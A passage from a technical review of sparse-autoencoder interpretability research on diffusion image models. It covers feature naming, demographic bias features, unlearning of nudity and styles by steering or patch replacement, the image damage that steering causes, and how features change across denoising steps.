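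They also tested a dictionary whose entries are actual activations copied from the training data. It scored about as well as the SAE. On inspection, its entries mostly corresponded to colours, textures and regions of the image, while SAE features more often corresponded to objects such as hats and faces. The score measures whether a description fits the highlighted areas, so a feature for red patches could score as well as a feature for blood, even though the blood feature would be much more useful for tracing violent images.

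A name based on a feature's most strongly activating images is also only a hypothesis. If those images all show blood, the feature might still respond more weakly to red wine, ketchup and wet paint, which would not appear among them. Shabalin and colleagues used only strongly activating images in their scoring, and they warn that their method may pick up simple properties such as colour. A stricter test would use the name to predict where the feature is active in new images, including images that activate it weakly and images of things that merely look like blood.

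*CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) argues that naming features this way is less reliable for images than for text. A word is a separate unit with a fairly clear meaning, so the words that activate a feature suggest a name for it. But a smile in an image changes the mouth, cheeks and eyes together, so it is unclear which feature should count as the smiling feature.

### Features for gender, age and race

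Investigators who already know which attribute they care about can search for the features that predict it without naming features first. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with DiffLens in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They studied Stable Diffusion and P2, a diffusion model that generates faces without a prompt. For each model, they trained an SAE on the U-Net's bottleneck, the lowest-resolution layer in the middle of the network. The SAE had 5,120 features for Stable Diffusion and 4,096 for P2.

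They then trained a small classifier to predict gender, age or race from the bottleneck activations and measured how much each feature contributed to its prediction:

$$S(s_i) = (s_i - s'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(s' + \alpha(s - s')\big)}{\partial s_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here, $s$ is the list of feature strengths for a picture, and $s'$ is a baseline, such as all zeros. $F$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to a group, for example women. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, all the features move together from the baseline to their actual strengths, and the integral averages the gradient along the way. A feature gets a high score if it is far from its baseline and the classifier's output is sensitive to it. Shi and colleagues added up the scores over 1,000 generated pictures per attribute and all denoising steps, then kept the highest-scoring features.

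Unlike the concept score, this method accounts for how features combine in the prediction. But $F$ depends on a classifier that takes the bottleneck as input, so a high score shows that a feature affects the classifier's prediction, but not necessarily the finished picture. Shi and colleagues checked the effect on the picture by multiplying the selected features during generation, by about 1.5 for gender and by up to 5 for race. The program selected a group at random for each batch, as in the layer-steering experiments by Zaleska and colleagues.

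The table shows the fairness discrepancy for P2, where zero means an even split. Latent Editing, one of the methods compared, shifts the bottleneck activations along a learned direction without using an SAE.

| Method | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified P2 | 0.226 | 0.592 | 0.718 |
| DiffLens | 0.002 | 0.401 | 0.447 |
| Latent Editing | 0.003 | 0.606 | 0.317 |

The unmodified model generated about two women for every man, and both methods made the split nearly even. DiffLens did better than the other method on age and worse on race. On Stable Diffusion, the model used in the earlier comparison with layer steering, DiffLens reduced gender and age bias much more than racial bias. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some racial features are hard to identify precisely.

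They also tested the two parts of the method separately, using gender in P2. They edited either single neurons or SAE features, and chose which ones to edit by either their activation or the gradient score.

| What they edited | How they chose it | Fairness discrepancy | Similarity to original picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Activation | 0.190 | 0.81 |
| Neurons | Gradient score | 0.072 | 0.86 |
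| SAE features | Activation | 0.303 | 0.94 |
| SAE features | Gradient score | 0.002 | 0.95 |

Choosing SAE features by activation made the model more biased. Much of the reduction in bias came from the gradient score, which helped even with ordinary neurons. The SAE's main advantage is that it changes the rest of the image less, as one would expect if single neurons encode gender together with other things.

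Shi and colleagues inspected the selected features and found several that represented specific visual traits rather than simply gender. One corresponded to short hair and another to a moustache. A feature for posing side-on contributed to both gender and age, because the model often drew older men in that pose. Several visual stereotypes inside the model can therefore look like a single bias in the output. Strengthening these features may well balance the number of men and women while making the individual pictures more stereotyped, which the fairness discrepancy wouldn't measure.

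### Aligning features with chosen concepts

He and colleagues selected features by their effect on the picture. They studied diffusion models that generate faces, dogs or churches without text prompts. Their SAE turned the 512 numbers at each bottleneck position into 65,536 features. For each concept, they trained a linear map that converts feature strengths into a change to the activations. The training rewarded changes that brought the picture closer, as measured by CLIP, to a description such as "smiling face", and penalised other changes to the pixels. They then chose the features with the largest weights in this map to represent the concept.

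They tested whether these features could also detect the concept in sets of images where half contained it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Concept | Best feature | Best 4 | Best 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 67.1% | 85.1% | 99.3% |
| Big nose | 67.5% | 73.6% | 81.8% |
| Young | 65.5% | 75.7% | 85.5% |
| No beard | 75.7% | 85.1% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair | 67.7% | 84.3% | 93.8% |

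For most of these concepts, the top feature was wrong about a third of the time. Even in a dictionary this large, information about something as simple as a smile was spread across several features. Better single detectors may exist, since He and colleagues ranked features by how useful they were for editing. They also compared the results only with guessing, so it isn't clear how accurate 16 random features would have been.

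Editing worked best with a single feature. He and colleagues divided the change in the intended attribute by the average change in all the other attributes. With one feature, this ratio was 4.5 for smiling but only 1.1 for a big nose, so the nose edit changed the nose barely more than it changed the other attributes on average. For smiling, editing more features made the edit less precise, even though the extra features improved detection. The features that best detect a concept may therefore work poorly for editing it.

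These edits are also indirect evidence about the features, because they followed directions that the linear map had learned with CLIP's help, which can differ from the features' own decoder directions. A successful edit shows that the learned direction can produce a smile, but not that the feature normally does. None of the concepts was harmful. The same procedure could be used to look for features related to nudity or violence, but He and colleagues didn't test this.

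### Looking for causes that nobody listed

An investigator who searches only for nudity, blood and weapons can miss an unexpected cause. For example, some I2P prompts may produce nudity through a mythological or painterly style. If most nude images in the comparison set look like classical paintings, a feature for classical paintings could score high for nudity. The investigator would then label it a nudity feature and overlook the role of style.

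Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, started without a list of concepts. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, and generated new pictures from the same captions with Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. DINOv2, a vision model, converted the real and generated images into vectors, and an SAE with 32,000 features split these into concepts. For each concept $k$, they calculated

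$$\delta(k) = \sigma\big(\bar\xi_k^{\text{generated}} - \bar\xi_k^{\text{real}}\big)$$

where $\bar\xi_k$ is the average strength of the feature and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A value of 0.5 means no difference. They called a concept suppressed below 0.1 and exaggerated above 0.9. These cut-offs correspond to a fall or rise of about 2.2 in average strength, so they depend on the scale of the features and don't translate directly into a share of images.

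The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents. The models exaggerated wooden backgrounds, palm trees and the shadows under animals. Few people would have listed any of these concepts in advance. All four models were more likely to suppress concepts than to exaggerate them, and differences tended to be larger for concepts that were rare in the real images.

The two versions of Stable Diffusion had very similar profiles, with a correlation of 0.82. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a correlation of only 0.41 with PixArt and 0.46 with Kandinsky. Bohacek and colleagues describe all four models as trained on LAION-5B, so sharing a source of training images doesn't by itself determine which concepts a model gets wrong. Some differences may also come from vague captions that leave out parts of the original image.

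This SAE takes finished images as input, not the generator's activations, so it can compare very different generators but cannot explain the patterns it finds. If nude figures were much more common in the generated pictures than in the real ones, the comparison would show the excess but not its cause.

Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIGen*, looked for unexpected concepts inside the generator. They trained an SAE on bottleneck activations and ranked its features by

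$$s_i = d_i\,(1 - \nu_i)$$

Here $\nu_i$ is the share of pictures in which feature $i$ is active, and $d_i$ is how much those pictures differ from the average picture, as measured by CLIP. After rescaling, both run from 0 to 1. A high score means that the feature is rare and visually distinctive. The score uses distance as well as rarity because some rarely active features are just noise.

In SDXL's pictures of doctors, the search found a feature for female doctors without using gender labels. It also found features for doctors in framed portraits and doctors with a medical chart behind them. When 25 people looked at random sets of ten Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures of doctors, each of the top six attributes for that model appeared in an average of only 1.2 pictures per set. The method can therefore uncover underrepresented groups that an investigator forgot to list, along with many details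 unrelated to fairness.

A language model still chose the names by looking at the top-activating images, so they need the same checks as any other label. Features were also harder to interpret in FLUX.1, where more of the high-scoring ones had diffuse heatmaps and no obvious meaning. Sreelatha and colleagues suggest that this may partly reflect the layer they chose and the small number of denoising steps. The method also can't find what the model never learned to represent, so if that includes a particular group of people, no feature will reveal that they are missing.

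## Changing sparse features to test whether they cause the output

To find out whether an SAE feature for nudity helps produce nude figures or only responds to them, researchers change the feature while the model generates an image and check whether the nudity disappears. Most of this work aims to remove unwanted content rather than explain it, and the reported removal rates are often high. But changing a feature can also remove nudity simply by ruining the image.

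### Two ways to change a feature

One way is to steer as with a probe, adding a multiple $\alpha$ of the feature's decoder direction $d_i$ to an activation $x$:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

The other way is to rescale the feature, multiplying its strength $z_i$ by a factor $m$ before the decoder rebuilds the activation. The program can also add back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that everything except the edited feature stays the same:

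$$x' = x + (m-1)\,z_i\,d_i$$

Rescaling is therefore also a shift along $d_i$, but the size of the shift depends on how active the feature was.

Rescaling with $m=0$ removes exactly what the feature contributed and changes nothing where the feature was inactive, much like deleting a word from the prompt. Subtracting a fixed multiple of $d_i$ shifts every activation by the same amount, so it might suppress nudity even in an image where the feature was inactive and can't have caused the nudity.

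A negative $m$ does more than remove the feature. If a feature has a strength of 3 and $m$ is −10, the program subtracts $33\,d_i$, eleven times what the feature contributed. Feature strengths are normally zero or positive, so the model would rarely produce such an activation by itself.

### SAEs in the image network

In SAeUron, Cywiński and Deja multiply SAE features by negative factors. They disabled each of the U-Net's cross-attention blocks in turn to choose where to place the SAE. Disabling one block damaged objects the most, and disabling the next almost eliminated artistic styles, so they trained a separate SAE directly after each of these two blocks. SAeUron selects features by their concept score and, at every denoising step, multiplies them by $m = \gamma\mu_i$ wherever they are more active than average. Here $\mu_i$ is the feature's average strength on images of the concept, and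 $\gamma$ is −1 for styles and between −1 and −30 for objects.

On UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object and 50 styles, SAeUron could remove a style by changing a single feature per step. A classifier no longer recognised the unwanted style in 96.8% of images, and it still recognised other styles and the objects about 98% of the time. Objects were harder to remove, with a success rate of 84.2%, and the classifier's accuracy on styles fell to 76.8%.

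Cywiński and Deja also gave the model an empty prompt, added the directions of a style's features, and got images in that style. Together, removing and creating a style are better evidence of the features' influence than removal alone, but they show only examples of the created images and don't report a success rate.

A concept is often spread over several features, so in *SAEmnesia*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) train the SAE with labels taken from the prompts. They assign one feature to each concept and add a loss term that rewards activation of this feature when the concept is present. This let them remove objects with a weaker intervention (an average $\gamma$ of −6.6, compared with −21.25 for SAeUron). The classifier failed to recognise the unwanted object in 94.7% of images, compared with 87.2% in their own run of SAeUron.

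The labels make the features easier to use but harder to interpret. Training rewards the horse feature for responding to horses, so its accuracy as a detector doesn't show that the model itself relies on that direction. The features also weren't fully separate. Cats and dogs had the same most active feature at ten denoising steps, as they did in SAeUron. After SAEmnesia removed nine objects in sequence, average accuracy on the remaining objects and the styles was only 60.9%.

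For nudity, SAEmnesia's developers trained an SAE on Stable Diffusion 1.4. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, a later paper by Cassano and colleagues, compares SAEmnesia with SAeUron on all 4,703 I2P prompts. The unmodified model's images contained 743 detections of exposed body parts. SAeUron reduced this to 18, and SAEmnesia to 47 with one feature and 9 with two.

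### An SAE in the text encoder

Features can also be changed before the image network receives the prompt. Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, trained an SAE on the tenth of the twelve layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. To remove nudity, they encode a phrase made up of words such as "naked" and "nude", pass its vectors $x_C$ through the SAE, and add a negative multiple of the result to the prompt's vectors:

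$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}\big(\lambda\,\mathrm{Enc}(x_C)\big)$$

At $\lambda=-0.5$, the share of I2P images with nudity fell from 17.8% to 0.36%. Weaker steering reduced it less, to 2.59% at $\lambda=-0.1$ and 0.87% at $\lambda=-0.3$. On four sets of adversarial prompts, with $\lambda=-0.7$, the average rate fell from 87.1% to 4.3%.

The adversarial results are more informative, because the SAE was trained on the I2P prompts. Its advantage on I2P was also small, since a simple negative prompt, which uses guidance to steer away from listed words, reduced nudity to 0.74%. On the adversarial prompts, the negative prompt left nudity at an average of 27.0%, far more than Concept Steerers did.

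The steering didn't seem to harm ordinary images. In a study with 50 safe images, 22 participants preferred the steered version 44.7% of the time and the original 44.9%. Kim and Ghadiyaram note that stronger steering can change an object's appearance or identity. They also show examples from FLUX, so the approach isn't limited to U-Nets.

The main problem for attribution is that the program subtracts the same features whatever the prompt contains. Suppose an I2P prompt describes a mythological painting and its text vectors contain no nudity features. Subtracting those features could still lead the model to draw clothes. The experiment shows that text vectors can control nudity, but not that nudity features in the original prompt caused it. Checking whether those features were active before the subtraction would help establish whether they did.

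### When steering damages the image

In *Look But Don't Touch*, Cassano and colleagues compared four SAEs to examine what happens to the image when SAE steering removes an object. SAeUron and SAEmnesia rescale features. G-SAE and an existing SAE for SDXL Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, subtract decoder directions wherever they detect the object. G-SAE is a supervised design from language-model research that the researchers adapted to Stable Diffusion 1.5.

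They recorded activations before and after steering, using each method's median strength, and measured how many values fell outside the normal range. Then they used a vision-language model to check the images for grey or white blobs, nearly blank images and ghostly outlines. It detected these artifacts in only 1% to 2% of images from the unmodified models.

| SAE | Intervention | Activation values outside the normal range | Images with artifacts |
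|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | Rescaling | 27.6% | 57.0% |
| SAEmnesia | Rescaling | 28.0% | 49.8% |
| G-SAE | Subtracting | 18.8% | 43.1% |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | Subtracting | 83.7% | 61.0% |

Steering also lengthened the activation vectors, some to about 1,000 from a normal length of around 100. Later layers had never received such inputs during training, so it's not surprising that they produced damaged images.

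Some of the damage may come from how these methods edit activations. Cywiński and Deja add the SAE's reconstruction error back after rescaling, but the formula in *Look But Don't Touch* omits this step. SAeUron's SAE for objects misses about 18% of the variance in the activations, so leaving out the error would remove a lot of unrelated information. This omission can't explain all of the damage, because the two methods that subtract directions also produced artifacts, and they don't replace the activation with a reconstruction.

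These artifacts make the removal rates harder to interpret. UnlearnCanvas counts an object as removed whenever the classifier fails to recognise it, so a grey blob in place of a horse counts as a success, just as a clean picture of an empty field does. If changing a feature destroys the image, the horse's disappearance is weak evidence that the feature caused the horse to appear, because any large enough disturbance could have the same effect.

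The nudity results have the same problem. When SAEmnesia used one feature to remove nudity, 98% of the edited images had artifacts. The drop in nudity detections from 743 to 47 is therefore weak evidence about whether that feature normally produces nudity. Standard quality scores did not reveal the artifacts, since the score for how well images match their prompts fell only from 31.3 to 31.0. Researchers usually calculate these scores on ordinary captions, where a nudity feature is rarely active.

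Damage to an image doesn't always make an object in it unrecognisable. With the SDXL Turbo SAE, 61% of images had artifacts, but the classifier failed to recognise the unwanted object in only 13.9%. So high removal rates can't be dismissed as damage alone, but they still need a comparison that keeps the image intact.

### Replacing patches instead of steering

Cassano and colleagues propose using SAE features only to locate the object. Their method marks every position where one of the object's features is more active than average, along with the neighbouring positions. It then replaces the activations there with activations from randomly chosen unmarked positions in the same image:

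$$x'_{p} = \begin{cases} x_{q}, \quad q \text{ chosen at random from the unmarked positions} & \text{if } p \text{ is marked}\\ x_p & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Each replacement is an activation the model has just computed for another part of the image, so it is much closer to what later layers normally receive.

| SAE | Artifacts, steering | Artifacts, replacement | Object removed, steering | Object removed, replacement |
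|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 57.0% | 16.3% | 87.2% | 85.4% |
| SAEmnesia | 49.8% | 15.5% | 94.7% | 91.4% |
| G-SAE | 43.1% | 22.5% | 78.1% | 94.0% |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | 61.0% | 8.0% | 13.9% | 14.4% |

For SAeUron and SAEmnesia, replacement removed objects almost as often as steering did, with less than a third of the artifacts. For G-SAE, replacement removed more objects than steering and halved the artifacts. Replacement made almost no difference to the removal rate in SDXL Turbo, where the object usually remained.

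Human ratings suggest that the automatic judge underestimated the damage from steering. On a sample of 150 images, 18 people found artifacts in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's images, compared with the judge's 39.5%. With patch replacement, people found them in 10.0% and the judge in 14.0%. In a second study, 26 people compared 47 pairs of images and, excluding ties, preferred patch replacement to SAEmnesia's steering 95.5% of the time. But they rated both images as bad in about a fifth of all 1,183 responses.

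The improvement also varied between objects. With SAeUron's features, replacement cut the artifact rate from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds, but only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs. For humans, it stayed at 31.4%. Cassano and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the SAE detects each object. If they are right, this is a concern for nudity and violence, which usually involve people.

On I2P, replacement left 21 detections with SAeUron's features, slightly more than the 18 left by steering. With SAEmnesia's features, replacement left fewer detections than steering: 27 instead of 47 in the one-feature version, and 7 instead of 9 in the two-feature version. The one-feature version's artifact rate fell from 98% to 39.7%, which is still high.

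Replacement didn't make removal more robust when Cassano and colleagues tested it with UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that searches for extra tokens to bring the object back. The removal rate under attack was 34.2% for steering and 28.3% for replacement with SAeUron's features, and 57.5% and 56.2% with SAEmnesia's. With SAEmnesia's features, replacement lost fewer percentage points than steering, but its rate was lower before the attack. These figures may exaggerate how often the attack succeeds, because Cywiński and Deja inspected attacked SAeUron images and found that the object was still absent, while the classifier's predictions had become largely random.

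Patch replacement gives cleaner evidence than steering, but about whole activations rather than the chosen feature. It replaces the entire activation at each marked position, including everything unrelated to that feature. If the horse disappears and the rest of the image stays intact, the activations at those positions were needed to draw the horse. This doesn't show that the horse feature's direction was the part of the activations that was needed.

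An SAE heatmap can also mark the right object but miss some of the activations that produce it. When Cassano and colleagues replaced only the positions that SAeUron's features marked, and not the neighbouring positions, the removal rate fell from 85.4% to 49.1%. Enough information apparently remained in the neighbouring positions for the model to redraw the object about half the time.

Language-model researchers have found a similar gap between detecting a concept and controlling it. Cassano and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark in which SAEs did worse at steering than simpler methods such as prompting. In another language-model study, which *D-Scope* cites, choosing features by their effect on the output improved steering. SAeUron instead chooses features by what activates them, which is easier.

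### Testing the right feature against a wrong one

*D-Scope* extends these tests to diffusion transformers. It trains 150 SAEs on SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, two models that generate an image in one step. The SAEs differ in layer, type and how the activations were prepared.

As in FLUX.1, an SAE could reconstruct activations well while leaving most of its features unused. One SAE explained 99.97% of the variance in the activations with only 1.5% of its features. In a sample of its features, only 0.5% were active in at least 64 of 1,000 images, the minimum for collecting enough examples to interpret them. The model may therefore represent blood even if a search of such a dictionary finds no feature for it. In every comparison, starting the SAE's offset at the average activation increased the share of features in use.

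In the steering experiments, each feature is described by the image patches that activated it most. To turn a dress red, the program finds the feature whose patches best match the difference between "red dress" and "dress", then adds that feature's direction to the activations in the dress region. The benchmark has 1,000 cases, covering 100 changes to colour, material, texture, appearance or shape. SigLIP 2, an image-text model, scores how well the edited region matches the description.

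The dense comparison method had more information because it also generated a second image from a prompt for the desired result. It used the average difference between the two sets of activations as its direction. The best SAEs achieved 86% of this method's improvement on SANA-Sprint, 78% on Nitro-1-PixArt and 86% on SANA, the slower model from which SANA-Sprint was distilled. The averages over all the SAEs tested were 79%, 69% and 82%, respectively.

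A single feature can therefore produce much of the effect of a direction tailored to the edit. Both methods benefited, though, because the program tried ten steering strengths in each case and kept the one with the highest score. SigLIP 2 also helped choose the SAE features that it later scored. The benchmark doesn't include a randomly chosen feature, which might also have scored higher with the best of ten attempts. Better edits also didn't consistently change the rest of the image less.

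A smaller experiment on artistic styles did include a wrong-feature control. For each of ten styles, the researchers rescaled the feature with the highest concept score, then repeated the test with the feature and settings for a different style. They kept the SAE's reconstruction error. They chose the dictionary that removed the most style while preserving at least 90% accuracy on other styles and on objects, and they made this choice using the same data as for the final results.

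| Model and dictionary | Style removed, right feature | Style removed, wrong feature | Accuracy on other styles | Accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint, chosen dictionary | 53.8% | 3.5% | 96.4% | 92.5% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt, chosen dictionary | 44.0% | 1.2% | 94.9% | 97.0% |
| SANA-Sprint, dictionary with high removal | 89.0% | 49.5% | 52.6% | 57.8% |

In the first two rows, changing the wrong feature had essentially no effect, since the classifier made about as many mistakes on unmodified images. Changing the right feature removed about half of the style and left most other content recognisable. This is much better evidence of a causal role than SAeUron's higher removal rates for objects.

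The third row shows that a removal rate can be misleading on its own. This dictionary's rate of 89.0% is far higher than those of the other two, but much of it was probably due to general damage to the images. Changing the wrong feature also "removed" the style about half the time, and the classifiers often failed to recognise styles and objects that should have stayed.

Even with the better dictionaries, results varied by style and model. In SANA-Sprint, changing one feature removed the mosaic style from every image but the neon style from only 2.5%. In Nitro-1-PixArt, the rates were 32.5% for mosaic and 90% for neon. In some images, the classifier no longer detected the style although brushwork or mosaic tiles were still visible.

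*D-Scope* found a feature in SANA-Sprint that detects nudity but didn't change that feature during generation, so it isn't known whether it helps the model draw nude figures or only responds to them. The researchers chose the feature using 77 images that people had labelled nude or non-nude. They then tested it on 118 images with different scenes and prompt templates, and it ranked nude images above non-nude ones 98% of the time. Of the test images, 35 showed nudity and 83 didn't, including 40 deliberately difficult images of things like swimwear and bare limbs. The researchers set no cut-off, so the result doesn't give an error rate for a filter.

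## Whether findings at one denoising step hold at the others

At each denoising step, a diffusion model recomputes the activations at every image position from a slightly less noisy latent. In a fifty-step run, each position therefore has fifty activations at every layer, and a finding about one of them may not hold for the others. A language model also runs many times to produce one answer, but each run adds a token and leaves the activations at earlier tokens unchanged.

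The network's input changes so much during generation that the same direction in its activations may mean different things at different steps. A feature can also keep its meaning but become stronger or weaker. Even if the feature stays the same, its effect on the picture can differ between steps. In a 50-step run, a change at step 3 passes through 47 more steps, which may build on it or undo it, while a change at step 48 passes through only two.

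### How much the activations change

*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) recorded activations from a layer in the middle of Stable Diffusion 1.5's U-Net over 50 steps. Activations from roughly the first 10 to 15 steps formed one group, and those from the remaining steps formed another, within which they differed mainly in scale. A probe trained at step 30 may therefore still work at step 45 after rescaling, but there is less reason to expect it to work at step 5.

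In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained a single SAE on four U-Net blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL, which let them follow the same features through generation. They compared each concept's five strongest features at each step with its five strongest at the first step. The average overlap fell during generation in all four blocks, including from 0.746 to 0.485 in a block from the first half of the U-Net.

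Concepts also shifted between blocks during denoising. The early block's features for trains and horses were active at first and then faded, while a later block's features for the same objects appeared only afterwards. The early block still contributed most for the majority of concepts, but someone who looked only at the last few steps would underestimate its role.

### Layout first, then style

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) tested what features at different steps can predict and control. They trained separate SAEs for the first, middle and last steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and labelled each feature with the objects it overlapped in generated pictures. They used the features to predict where the object named by each noun in a new prompt would appear.

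At the first step, the predicted regions had an intersection over union of about 0.26 with the objects in the finished pictures. That is modest, since marking the whole image as the object scored about 0.20 in the DAAM tests, which used different pictures. But the model's own estimate of the clean picture showed nothing recognisable at that step. The predictions improved until the middle of generation and then levelled off.

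Tinaz and colleagues next tried to change the pictures in two tests. In the first, they pushed an object, such as a dog or an apple, into a chosen quarter of the image by adding its features there and subtracting them elsewhere. In the second, the style test, they added a feature for cartoons, paintings or beach scenes everywhere, and counted the edit as a success if CLIP scored the new picture as closer to the concept than the original was. The last column gives the LPIPS distance between the original and edited pictures in the style test, where a higher number means a bigger change.

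| When they intervened | Object in the chosen quarter | Closer to the chosen style | Change to the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

Chance in the layout test is 25%, so moving objects worked well early and hardly at all later. The early test used ten times the steering strength of the middle one, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair. But the late test also used more strength than the middle one and still did no better than chance, so strength alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

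Style was easiest to change in the middle of denoising. Early interventions altered the whole composition without producing the intended style. The choice of features may partly explain this failure. The SAEs for different steps share no features, so Tinaz and colleagues had to find an early "cartoon" feature by comparing its labels with those of the middle one. The 78% success rate for late interventions is misleading, because any increase in the CLIP score counted as a success, and the visible changes were only minor differences in texture.

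A failed intervention at one step is therefore weak evidence that a feature doesn't matter. If changing a feature at step 30 doesn't affect the layout, the feature may already have had its effect at step 5. Gender doesn't fit this sequence neatly, since Chen and colleagues shifted it early in generation and Zaleska and colleagues shifted it after step 15. Tinaz and colleagues didn't test harmful content.

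### How averaging can hide a cause

Many methods combine all the steps into one score, as DAAM does for attention weights and DiffLens does for features. An invented example shows what this can miss. Suppose a feature responds to a reclining body during the first 10 of 50 steps and to folds of fabric after that. Its average strengths are:

| Pictures | Steps 1–10 | Steps 11–50 | All 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
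| Nude | 4 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Clothed | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |

The averages over all the steps are identical, so a search based on them would discard the feature even if removing it during the first ten steps prevented the nudity.

Averaging over steps can also mislead when a feature's meaning doesn't change. If a feature is 4 units stronger in nude pictures for the first ten of 50 steps and no different afterwards, its average difference is 0.8. A feature that is 1 unit stronger throughout would rank above it, even if it had no effect on the picture. In SAeUron, Cywiński and Deja avoid this problem by scoring features separately at each step. But a dictionary trained equally on all 50 steps gets only a fifth of its data from the first ten, so it may represent early features less well.

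### One-step models as a shortcut

Researchers can avoid these complications by studying a model that generates a picture in one step. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues did this in *One-Step is Enough* (2024) with SDXL Turbo, which needs only one to four steps. They trained SAEs on four U-Net blocks during one-step generation, then applied the SAEs to runs with more steps.

The SAEs still explained a large share of the variance in four-step Turbo and even in ordinary SDXL with 20 steps. The features active at neighbouring steps also overlapped heavily. Neither result shows that a feature keeps its meaning, and comparing neighbouring steps can miss gradual change. For example, if the vector of feature strengths rotated by 1.5 degrees in the same direction at each step, neighbouring steps would have a cosine similarity above 0.999, but the first and fiftieth would be 73.5 degrees apart, with a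 similarity of 0.28. Lei and Yao's comparison with the first step is a better test of gradual change, and they found a substantial shift.

The best evidence that one-step features transfer comes from editing pictures in four-step Turbo. Surkov and colleagues took SAE features from one picture, such as a pig, and inserted them while the model generated another, such as a bunny. For the same amount of change to the picture, this matched the intended result better than inserting single neurons or whole activations in eight of nine kinds of edit, the exception being deleting objects.

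The evidence for longer runs consists of examples rather than success rates, so it shows that transfer is possible but not how often it works. In ordinary SDXL, starting an intervention later preserved more of the original picture, and features in the block associated with style took effect later than those in the block associated with composition. Features from one-step FLUX.1 Schnell also produced recognisable changes in FLUX.1 Dev with 25 steps.

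Longer runs usually involve guidance too, which Turbo doesn't use by default. Suppose adding a feature changes the network's noise prediction by $\delta$. If the program adds the feature both with and without the prompt, the guided prediction becomes

$$(\epsilon_\varnothing+\delta) + s\big[(\epsilon_c+\delta)-(\epsilon_\varnothing+\delta)\big] = \hat\epsilon + \delta$$

where $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_\varnothing$ are the predictions with and without the prompt. The change cancels inside the brackets, so guidance doesn't amplify it. Adding the feature only with the prompt gives a change of $s\delta$. Adding it with the prompt and subtracting it without gives $(2s-1)\delta$. At a guidance scale of 7.5, these changes are 1, 7.5 and 14 times $\delta$.

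Surkov and colleagues found that the last option worked best. When they added a feature for tiger texture to both predictions, no tiger texture appeared, even at twice the strength. A feature that clearly matters in a one-step model can therefore look irrelevant in a guided model because of how the researcher added it.

### Dictionaries that take the step into account

Another approach is to tell the SAE which step an activation came from. *TIDE* does this for diffusion transformers by rescaling and shifting the activations by amounts that depend on the step. *DifFRACT* (2026) uses the same idea in this form:

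$$x' = x\odot\big(1+\mathrm{scale}(e_t)\big)+\mathrm{shift}(e_t)$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $e_t$ is a vector that represents the step, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The network learns the functions "scale" and "shift" during training. If activations are twice as large at one step as at another, the adjustment can compensate, so the dictionary doesn't need separate features for the two steps.

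The benefit of adjusting for the denoising step varies a lot. *TIDE* found that an ordinary SAE worked fairly well but took a long time to train. *DifFRACT* applies the adjustment to transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Without step information, the transcoders for FLUX.1 Schnell's text tokens had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. This may be partly because joint attention brings information from the changing image into the text vectors.

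In SharedSAE, by contrast, step information made little difference to which features Lei and Yao selected. They chose the top ten features for each concept using different ranges of steps, then divided the number of features the selections shared by the number in either. The result was 0.735 with step information and 0.720 without, or between eight and nine shared features out of ten in both cases.

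Suppressing nudity features with SharedSAE reduced the number of SDXL images with any NudeNet detection from 59 to 1 on 142 I2P prompts. The suppression covered the whole denoising run, so this result doesn't show at which steps the features mattered. A detection count also can't rule out the kind of image damage that Cassano and colleagues found with other SAEs.

#### Finding when something entered the picture

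Yeung and colleagues tested whether a classifier could identify when a prompt had been switched from the change in feature strengths. They took 290 pairs of prompts and switched from one to the other, for example from a cat to a tiger, at denoising step 9, 19, 29 or 39.

They designed a new SAE for this purpose, called ReSAE. It first predicts each activation from the one ten steps earlier and keeps only the error:

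$$r_i = a_i - (W_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the activation at the $i$-th recorded step, and $W_i$ and $b_i$ come from a linear regression. Anything that carries over predictably from the previous recorded step drops out, so $r_i$ mostly contains what is new. The SAE then receives the first activation and all the errors from a run together, and each of its features describes a pattern over the whole run. The table compares four designs, with chance at 25%.

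| Design | All features | Five most informative features |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each step, trained on the errors | 63% | 42% |
| ReSAE | 45% | 40% |
| One dictionary applied to each step | 35% | 32% |
| SAE on whole runs, without removing the predictable part | 31% | 33% |

Separate SAEs identified the time best, since each of their features belongs to only one step, but nobody can follow a feature from one step to the next. ReSAE makes this possible and retains much of the timing information. It explained less of the variance in the original activations than the SAE on whole runs (47% compared with 58%), so the dictionary that reconstructs activations best isn't necessarily the best for identifying when something happened.

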